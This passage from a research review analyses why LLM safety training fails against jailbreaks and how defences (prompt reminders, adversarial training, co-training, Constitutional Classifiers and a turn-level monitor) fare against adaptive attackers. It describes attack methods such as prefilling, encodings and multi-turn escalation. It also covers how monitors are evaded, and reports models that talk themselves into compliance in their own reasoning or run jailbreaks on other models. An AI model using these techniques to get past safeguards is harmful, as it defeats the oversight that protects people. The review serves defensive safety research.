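Replay experiments show that earlier exchanges can change how a target model answers a request, but they don't explain why safety training fails to prevent the forbidden answer. Researchers have offered three main explanations. Safety training may conflict with the model's other training and cover fewer situations than that training does. It may affect little more than the opening words of a reply. Or the conversation may shift the model out of the internal state in which it refuses.

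All three explanations could be true at once, but the evidence for them differs in quality. Some studies only show that a measurement inside the model changes along with its behaviour. Others change the training, input or internal state and check whether the behaviour changes too, which is better evidence of a cause.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that a prompt can turn these into competing objectives, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or writing an unlikely continuation. It also proposes mismatched generalisation, in which a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it, because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training.

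If competing objectives make a model give way, removing the conflicting instruction should weaken the attack. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests when style rules excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when the rules were reversed. It complied with 22% when asked to start with an agreeable opening and 6% when asked to start with a neutral greeting, but the difference is only about five requests and could be chance.

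If generalisation is mismatched, an unusual format should work only on models that can interpret it. A common text encoding succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't decode the text. Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt and had no access to either model's weights or training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

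Combined techniques give further support. On Claude v1.3, three techniques succeeded separately on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests, so between them they covered at most 54%. A prompt combining all three succeeded on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the idea that techniques a model resists individually may together take it outside the range of its safety training. Claude v1.3 also refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, yet for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked.

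*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) applies both explanations to conversations. Following a user's instructions from turn to turn is part of being helpful, so it can compete with refusing, and safety training had included few multi-turn conversations. If these explanations are right, training on such conversations should help. They remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says the specific reasons for jailbreaks are "insufficiently understood".

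### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training takes a shortcut. A model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is therefore the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token:

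$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. A chatbot that has learned never to begin "The murderer is" may still complete the sentence if something else supplies those words.

Qi and colleagues first showed that the shortcut exists. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 requests. When they forced its replies to begin with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They then compared safety-trained and untrained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma at each position $k$ in a harmful reply $y$, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

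$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. This comparison is descriptive, but the team also intervened by further training the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary harmless examples.

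| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The results in the first two rows are unsurprising because the training examples closely resemble those attacks. The drop for GCG, which changes only the prompt, is better evidence that shallow training contributes to other failures.

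Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for the point of failure inside small open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting the reply with an agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then added a pattern of activity associated with harmful requests to the model's internal state while it wrote the reply. Refusals returned in 42% of cases when the pattern covered the first half of a short reply, but in only 6% when it covered the second half at double strength. In a separate test that covered the whole reply, random patterns of equal size restored refusal in about 13%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any way.

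Kwon also blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the supplied opening. This cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25% even in a version of the model with no safety training. The opening therefore seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, without having to switch off a special safety mechanism.

A model can continue a harmful reply even when it carries a clear internal signal that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal became easier to read as a harmful reply went on, provided the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. How deep safety training goes depends on how developers do it. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess the request before answering, and training changes its output most around the point where it decides.

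Multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo don't supply the opening of the target's reply, although Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's Claude had an interface that let users do so. Neither they nor Kwon tested a conversation. Their results make it plausible that a target's earlier answers could pull it towards compliance in a similar way, but don't show that this happens.

### What changes inside the model during a conversation

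A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers at every layer. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a token came from a harmful or a harmless exchange. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content.

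The team took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept each final, harmful reply fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. As they added turns, the probes generally classified fewer of the final reply's tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last turn to the last. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the probes classified much more of the same reply as harmful.

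The effect of the target's own replies was less consistent. Hiding its earlier replies made the final one look more harmful in some conversations and barely changed how harmful it looked in others. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave almost the same readings as the original, so it made little difference whether the earlier replies appeared as the model's own.

These interventions show that context changes the probes' outputs, but not that this change causes compliance, because Bullwinkel and colleagues never altered the model's internal state to see whether refusals returned. They also trained the probes only on single-turn examples, and they acknowledge that the probes may detect some other difference between those examples and Crescendo conversations.

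In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama-3-8B-Instruct during STAR, an attack that gives the target a role and softens the wording of the request. They measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed along a "refusal direction", a pattern that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusals. The final-layer reading was 2.35 for the direct request, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.01 after the third.

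Li and colleagues describe a steady drift away from refusal, but about 94% of the fall came in the first turn, so the role and the softer wording probably account for more of it than the accumulating conversation. The measurement is also correlational. They note that harmless technical and creative conversations have low readings too, so a low reading doesn't imply that a jailbreak is under way. A jailbreak can also succeed without a reading near zero. In the same analysis, readings stayed clearly positive under X-Teaming and ActorAttack, although both usually succeed against this model.

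A separate experiment gives better evidence that the history matters. Li and colleagues kept the final question unchanged but shuffled the earlier exchanges, cut some of them or inserted a refusal, and each change reduced compliance. Keeping only the last exchange worked better than keeping the last two, which fits the finding that many attacks have a short effective horizon. When the team removed the history from STAR, its success rate on JailbreakBench fell by about 25 points, from 94% to roughly 70%.

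STAR also replaces refusals in the history with invented harmless replies, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of attacks that leave the target's replies intact.

A single refusal direction may be too simple a measure. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3-8B trained to have several refusal directions. Adding any one of three directions to the model's internal state cut compliance below 10%, which is causal evidence that each can produce refusals independently. Jailbreak prompts weakened five of the directions by 10% to 58% but did not suppress all the directions created by the training. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) adds that readings taken only at the end of a text, or averaged over it, are not enough to detect jailbreaks robustly.

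### What "brittle" should mean

Calling a model brittle could mean that a small change makes it fail, that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, or that an attack developed on one model also works on others. A model can be brittle in one of these ways without the others.

Small changes can push a model either way when it is near the boundary between refusing and complying. There is good evidence of this sensitivity, at least in older open models. Supplying five tokens got harmful replies from Llama-2 in 42% of cases, and six small training updates on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Successful attacks can also be fragile. Most of the successful prompts that AutoRISE's developers re-sent to GPT-5.4 failed the next time.

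Failure under persistent search is harder to interpret. Language models choose their words partly at random, so few forbidden replies have a probability of exactly zero, and even a small chance adds up over many attempts. An attacker with unlimited attempts should therefore find some failures in almost any model, so finding one is weak evidence about how safe the model is, and the number of attempts needed is more informative. A goal with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt takes ten attempts on average, and one with a one-in-a-million chance takes a million.

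The cost can rise steeply as an attacker works through a set of goals, because the easy ones fall first. Suppose each goal has its own chance $p$ of being achieved in one attempt, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of goals still unbroken after $K$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

so 10% remain after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every goal had a 50% chance instead, only 0.2% would remain after nine.

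Results for CoFiBreak, Song and colleagues' trained attacker, show a similar unevenness. With one attempt per HarmBench goal, it succeeded on 13.2% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.7% against GPT-5-mini. If all goals were equally difficult and attempts were independent, these rates would have risen to about 76% and 68% after ten attempts, but they rose to only 52.8% and 35.2%.

### Failures that models share

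The effort of finding a jailbreak matters less if it works on many models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied this transfer between models by testing 10,329 single-turn jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten replies sampled per prompt from each model.

To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts each model represented as close neighbours. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, their similarity is the share of pairs that the sets have in common:

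$$m(G, G') = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

For each pair of models, the team then tested how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted its success on the other. The predictions were never poor for highly similar models, but they were sometimes good for dissimilar ones too. The finding is correlational and concerns which prompts transfer, not how many.

Angell and colleagues also tested the relationship by training one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests, mixing in some of its own refusals. The two became more similar internally, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator worked better on the original. Models can therefore come to share weaknesses without any training on harmful replies. But the training also changed how the imitator writes, so the experiment doesn't show that internal similarity was the cause.

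Other failures are specific to a model. In CoFiBreak's successful conversations, the most common strategy was fictional framing on GPT-5-mini and step-by-step requests on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top ten strategies made up only 47% to 55% of those used, so each model also had many less common weaknesses. Song and colleagues sent all three models the same scripts, so the differences can't simply reflect the attacker's choice of strategies.

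Broad strategies may transfer between models better than exact messages do. Mastermind's developers claim that its strategies capture general weaknesses, while Jain and colleagues found that successful messages rarely worked on a different model. A tester who fixes the failures found on one model, or by one attacker, may therefore miss many that matter with other models or attackers.

### Attacker and target capability

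How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion attack on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They first removed the attacker models' tendency to refuse, then gave each attack up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench goals.

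They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's score is $a$ and the target's is $t$, both as fractions, the typical relationship was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\big(\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\big) - 0.79, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

By this formula, an attacker scoring 80% succeeds on about 71% of goals against a target scoring 60%. The success rate falls to about 31% when the two models are equally capable, and to 8% when the attacker scores 60% and the target scores 80%. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them, and that better open models will make existing systems easier to attack.

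The relationship is a correlation across models, and newer models may have had better safety training as well as higher test scores. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, which suggests that safety training matters independently of capability. The formula also doesn't account for attackers trained specifically for jailbreaking. CoFiBreak's attacker is based on Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker general-purpose model than Claude Opus 4.6, yet it succeeded on more than half of the HarmBench goals in ten attempts.

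Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had argued that greater capability could create new weaknesses, as GPT-4's ability to read encoded text did. Their argument is compatible with the results from Panfilov and colleagues, whose attacks mostly imitate human persuasion, because a more capable model may resist persuasion better but also understand more formats that its safety training doesn't cover.

Capable general-purpose models can also run attacks with little human help. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions and let them converse with nine target models. They report 97.14% success on 70 requests across all model combinations. That percentage equals 68 of the 70 requests, so it may count a request as a success if any of the 36 attacker-target combinations succeeded. In that case, it would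 not measure how often a typical pairing succeeds.

A jailbroken model may also perform worse than it normally does. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40% in a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Since that version had no refusals to overcome, the loss presumably came from handling the jailbreak prompt.

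### Whether reasoning helps

A model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to notice the purpose of a request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. The attack success rate fell towards zero in many tests, with important exceptions. This is interventional evidence because the team changed the amount of reasoning directly.

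*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models when the reasoning stayed hidden, but when attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, so it may do little for a model with weak safety training. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 50 HarmBench goals and found that more reasoning effort did not reliably improve robustness.

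Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals, even when the training material is harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) compared open models before and after reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and code. Harmful requests from StrongREJECT succeeded less than 5% of the time before the training and 60% to 95% of the time afterwards. In 20% to 60% of the successes, the model complied after generating a justification in its own reasoning. Developers who train a model to reason therefore need to repeat its safety tests, since its earlier refusal rate may no longer apply.

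## Defence trials: safeguards tested against adaptive attackers

Developers can respond to these weaknesses by training the model differently, adding safety instructions to its prompt, or putting a separate filter around it. They have to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works, and the result depends heavily on the attack they choose.

### Why old attacks are a weak test

The easiest test is to collect prompts that jailbroke earlier models, send them to the defended model and count how many still work. Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot to refuse 500 questions that once revealed the murderer in a detective novel. The chatbot may refuse all 500 and still answer a question that isn't on the list, which is what an attacker will look for after repeated refusals.

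Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that most tests of published defences have this flaw or a related one. Some tests reuse a fixed set of prompts. Others run a general-purpose attack such as GCG with little computing power and don't adapt it to the defence. When the team adapted its attacks to 12 published defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

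Testing a defence with single prompts can also make it look stronger than it is in conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an earlier study in which human testers using multi-turn conversations succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that single-prompt attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time.

### What a fair trial needs

In a fair trial, the attacker knows how the defence works. Security researchers usually assume attackers have this knowledge, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone works out its design. An attacker that sees only refusals can also adapt, but it may need many messages to learn what an informed attacker knows from the start.

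The trial also needs a stated attack budget. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours isn't truly secure. A developer choosing between two imperfect safeguards also needs to know how much more computing power an attacker needs to break each one, and success rates at several budgets would show this.

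Finally, the trial has to measure how often the defence refuses harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The best test requests are harmless ones that look suspicious, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

A defence that passes such a trial may still be insecure. On a selected set of defences and tasks, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

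### Mastermind against three light defences

Li and colleagues tested Mastermind on five target models against three defences, none of which changes the target's weights.

- **Self-Reminder** adds safety instructions to the system prompt and to the user's message in the last turn.
- **SmoothLLM** randomly changes characters in the user's latest message and checks whether the model's replies stay consistent.
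- **Llama Guard 4**, a separate model, reads the conversation before each new message reaches the target. If it detects a violation, the attacker gets a refusal.

| Target | No defence | Self-Reminder | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 77% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 87% | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 90% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
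| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Average | 92% | 80% | 85% | 87% |

The reminders worked best. They also lowered the average harmfulness rating from 3.87 to 3.24 out of 5, so the replies that got through were probably less useful to an attacker.

Self-Reminder and SmoothLLM were developed for single-turn use, and their adaptation to conversations was fairly simple. A real service would have to add the reminder to every message, because any message could be the user's last. SmoothLLM's random changes work best against attacks that depend on exact characters, such as GCG's strings. Mastermind writes ordinary sentences, which still make sense with a few typos.

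Llama Guard 4 can analyse whole conversations, but in this set-up it ran before the target replied. It would therefore check a reply containing forbidden material only when the attacker sent another message, after the attack had already succeeded.

Mastermind adapts to the defended target's replies, so this is a better test than a fixed set of prompts. But Mastermind wasn't told about the defences, and an attacker that knew about them might succeed more often. Li and colleagues give no limit on total messages per goal. They also don't report how often the target wrongly refused harmless requests, so the reminders might have increased such refusals without the results showing it.

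### Training on generated attack conversations

A stronger approach is to train the target model on the kind of conversation that jailbreaks it. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming, their multi-agent attack, to generate XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 attack conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests. Where an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They trained two small open models on 14,000 of these conversations, mixed with ordinary training data.

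The results for Llama-3.1-8B depend on the attacker's budget. X-Teaming succeeded on 80.5% of goals against a version trained only on the ordinary data. For the version trained on XGuard-Train, the paper's text gives 22.6%, but its table gives 52.2%, with a note that X-Teaming used its largest search, with 50 plans per goal. The lower figure presumably comes from the standard search. If so, the larger budget reversed about half of the drop in the attack's success rate.

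Training had little effect on Llama's general abilities. The other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, dropped from 70% to 63% on a set of school mathematics problems.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, independently tested XGuard-Train and several other defences. They ran seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 harmful goals. Their own defence, TRACE, is unrelated to the method of the same name for training attackers. With TRACE, before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, weighs an innocent reading of the user's intent against a harmful one, and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. It then answers, answers cautiously or declines.

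| Attack | No defence | Safety reminders | XGuard-Train | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 21.7% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 71.7% | 58.3% | 20.8% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 40.8% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 25.8% | 28.3% | 14.2% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 25.2% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 11.7% | 19.2% | 4.2% |
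| Average | 74.9% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 14.5% |
| Harmless requests fully answered | 93.0% | 61.1% | 87.5% | 93.3% |

On attack success, XGuard-Train did no better than a few sentences of safety reminders. But the model given reminders fully answered only 61.1% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 87.5% for the model trained on XGuard-Train (last row). The reminders in Mastermind's trial may also have reduced how often the model fully answered such requests.

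TRACE did better on both measures, but its developers ran the comparison, and their training data included conversations from five of the seven attacks. It also makes the model write an average of 251 more tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 more under attack.

TRACE protects less well as the attacker makes more attempts. Miah and colleagues also tested it against AutoDAN-Turbo, the single-turn attack with a strategy library. With TRACE in place, the attack succeeded on 11.7% of goals within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. Without TRACE, it succeeded on 67.5% within three attempts and 90.8% within ten.

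### Training attacker and defender together

A fixed training set becomes outdated as attackers change. Co-training replaces it with an attacker that learns alongside the defender, so the defender keeps training against new attacks. In *MAGIC*, presented at ICML 2026, the attacker learns to rewrite harmful requests deceptively while the defender learns to recognise and refuse them. The attacker developed combinations of strategies that weren't in its starting material, and the defender resisted attacks better without becoming less helpful.

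Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, a similar method from Microsoft. They first train the attacker alone, because a defender that faces only weak attacks soon wins nearly every time and has little left to learn. The two models then take turns, with one frozen while the other trains. The defender tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,[1 - A] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\,[H]$$

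where $A$ scores how fully its reply serves a harmful goal and $H$ scores how helpful its reply is to a harmless request. Refusing everything would do well on the first term and badly on the second.

The table compares AdvGRPO with two earlier co-training methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, all using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The first three columns of results show attack success rates, and the last two show how often the model answered harmless requests from two test sets.

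| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN prompts | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

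AdvGame blocked the most attacks but also refused many of the harmless XSTest requests. Training against a larger attacker made AdvGRPO's defender safer, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell by about seven percentage points.

All these attack scores come from fixed sets of prompts, even though co-training is meant to prepare a model for attackers that change. AdvGRPO's defenders had trained only against single-turn attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained multi-turn attackers. The best one succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench goals against three models it hadn't trained on. Testing the finished defender against that attacker would be a harder test.

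The training attacker also settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is why the defender remained fairly weak against DAN prompts, which look quite different. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's wording varied didn't solve the problem. The researchers propose rewarding new strategies instead, much as CoFiBreak does.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

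A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate system to monitor its conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this for a narrow range of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution".

The first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required about 23% more computation. Further testing found attacks that got past this generation.

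In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, in the context of the preceding conversation. They asked human testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

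Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. With so few discoveries, the difference could be luck. If both designs were equally easy to break per query, the newer one would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. Search times are further evidence of an improvement, since the four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

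The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team added a less compute-intensive model to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. Together with other improvements, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for this version, but experts outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort.

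The final system first checks each exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. It sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those may have been harmful, so the share of harmless exchanges it would wrongly block is probably lower.

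Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* puts the number of attempts at about 198,000. The first generation had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, testers would expect to find about one in 198,000 attempts, and would find none about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the final system is harder to break than the first.

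This trial comes closest to being fair of those described here, because the testers could adapt freely and the developers measured both the effort spent and the effect on ordinary users. However, it covers eight questions about one group of dangers, so its results can't be compared directly with success rates on HarmBench, which covers many subjects that these classifiers don't try to block.

### TurnGate: deciding when to block

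In a long conversation, a monitor also has to block the exchange before an attacker gets the answer, but not so early that it interrupts people with innocent questions.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate to find that moment. The target drafts a reply $\tilde r_t$, and TurnGate reads it along with the user's question $q_t$ and the earlier conversation $h_{t-1}$. It then either passes the reply on or replaces it with a refusal. The right turn to block is the first at which the user would have enough information to achieve a harmful goal $g$:

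$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde r_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 1 if the information is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In a harmless conversation, that point never comes, so $t^*$ is infinite.

Suppose the detective novel has four suspects and a reader asks about their alibis one by one. The chatbot's first two answers each clear a suspect. Its draft of the third answer would clear another, leaving only one, so TurnGate should block it even though it doesn't name the murderer. If the draft said only that the third suspect was a quiet man, TurnGate could let it through. The question is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the user's messages couldn't tell the two drafts apart.

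To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity with a tree-search attacker, and 8,000 harmless ones on similar technical subjects. They first trained it on labelled turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the right turn and penalise it for blocking early, late or in harmless conversations. The table shows results on conversations held back from training.

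| Monitor | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| TurnGate, labelled turns only | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 84.0% |
| TurnGate, full training | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |

Llama Guard missed almost every attack because each exchange looked harmless. Reinforcement learning halved TurnGate's misses, mostly by making it block earlier. TurnGate still interrupted about one in six harmless conversations, but these were deliberately difficult cases, and ordinary users would probably see fewer interruptions.

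The team then let the attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks by backtracking and trying another route. With the smallest budget, one round of five tries, the attack succeeded on 26% of goals. With five rounds, it succeeded on just under 68%, although TurnGate had missed only 17.7% of recorded attacks. TurnGate still did better than the other monitors, the best of which failed on about 77% of goals at the largest budget.

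TurnGate's training may be more complicated than necessary. When Wei and colleagues retrained it, rewarding each decision only for its immediate result worked nearly as well as also counting rewards from all later turns. The monitor still reads the earlier conversation, so this doesn't mean it could do without that history.

Li and colleagues point out in their *SoK* survey that an attacker can also spread the questions over several conversations, which the provider then has to link.

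### Does protection carry over to other attackers?

Training against one attack can leave a model open to another. SafeMTData is an older set of training conversations from the team behind ActorAttack. In the X-Teaming paper, training Llama-3-8B on it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 79.0% to 21.4% and Crescendo's from 60.0% to 12.0%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. A test with only the first two attacks would have missed this weakness.

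XGuard-Train transferred better. In tests by Miah and colleagues, it cut X-Teaming's success rate by 36% relative to the undefended model. The reduction was larger for four of the other attacks, including Crescendo (62%), and smaller for ICON (25%) and Chain of Attack (19%). The variety of X-Teaming's conversations may have helped, but no experiment isolated its effect.

TRACE also held up fairly well. It cut the average success rate by 84% for the five attacks in its training data and by 70% for the two outside it, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA. Other defences in the same comparison were much less consistent across attacks. NBF, a filter that tracks how a conversation drifts, cut ICON's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5% but X-Teaming's only from 90.8% to 85.8%. Red-Queen-Guard, a model trained on attack conversations, cut X-Teaming's rate to 30.8% but ICON's only to 80.0%.

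Changing the subject of a conversation can weaken a defence as much as changing the attacker. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When they trained it only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of harmful chemistry conversations, compared with 11.8% when they trained it on chemistry. TurnGate also reduced the success of a different attack system, but by less than it reduced the success of the one used in training.

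These tests mostly use attackers built without the defence in mind, which probably makes the defences look stronger than they are. The experiments with trained attackers showed that an attacker can become far more successful against a particular model by practising on it, and someone could train one against a defended model in the same way. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew which signs of manipulation TRACE checks for could write messages that avoid them.

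## Tests of deployed systems: how developers and institutes use these tools

Most people use a language model through a product that adds a system prompt and filters, and any of these layers may stop a jailbreak that gets past the others. A test result therefore depends on which layers the tester switched on.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, gives results with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The model behaved appropriately throughout 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without the prompt, with a margin of error of 14 points, and 94% with it. In conversations about child safety, the prompt raised the figure from 84% to 100%. Neither test included the real-time filters that protect the finished product. A business that builds its own service on the model without adding safety instructions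 starts closer to the lower figures.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that testing only the finished product can miss a fault. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, several versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. In a test about evading biological screening, the versions with full safeguards always refused. An early version without the separate filters rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. About three weeks passed between SecureBio's first access and the public release.

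### Automated attackers before release

Anthropic ran two kinds of automated multi-turn test on Fable 5.1. In the first, its policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user, and Anthropic grades the conversation by rules specific to the type of harm. A new set of tests on influence operations has 16 such descriptions, with ten conversations for each. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure.

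The simulated user follows the experts' tactics, whereas an attacker like X-Teaming searches for better ones. These conversations therefore show how the model handles the kinds of misuse the experts thought of, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

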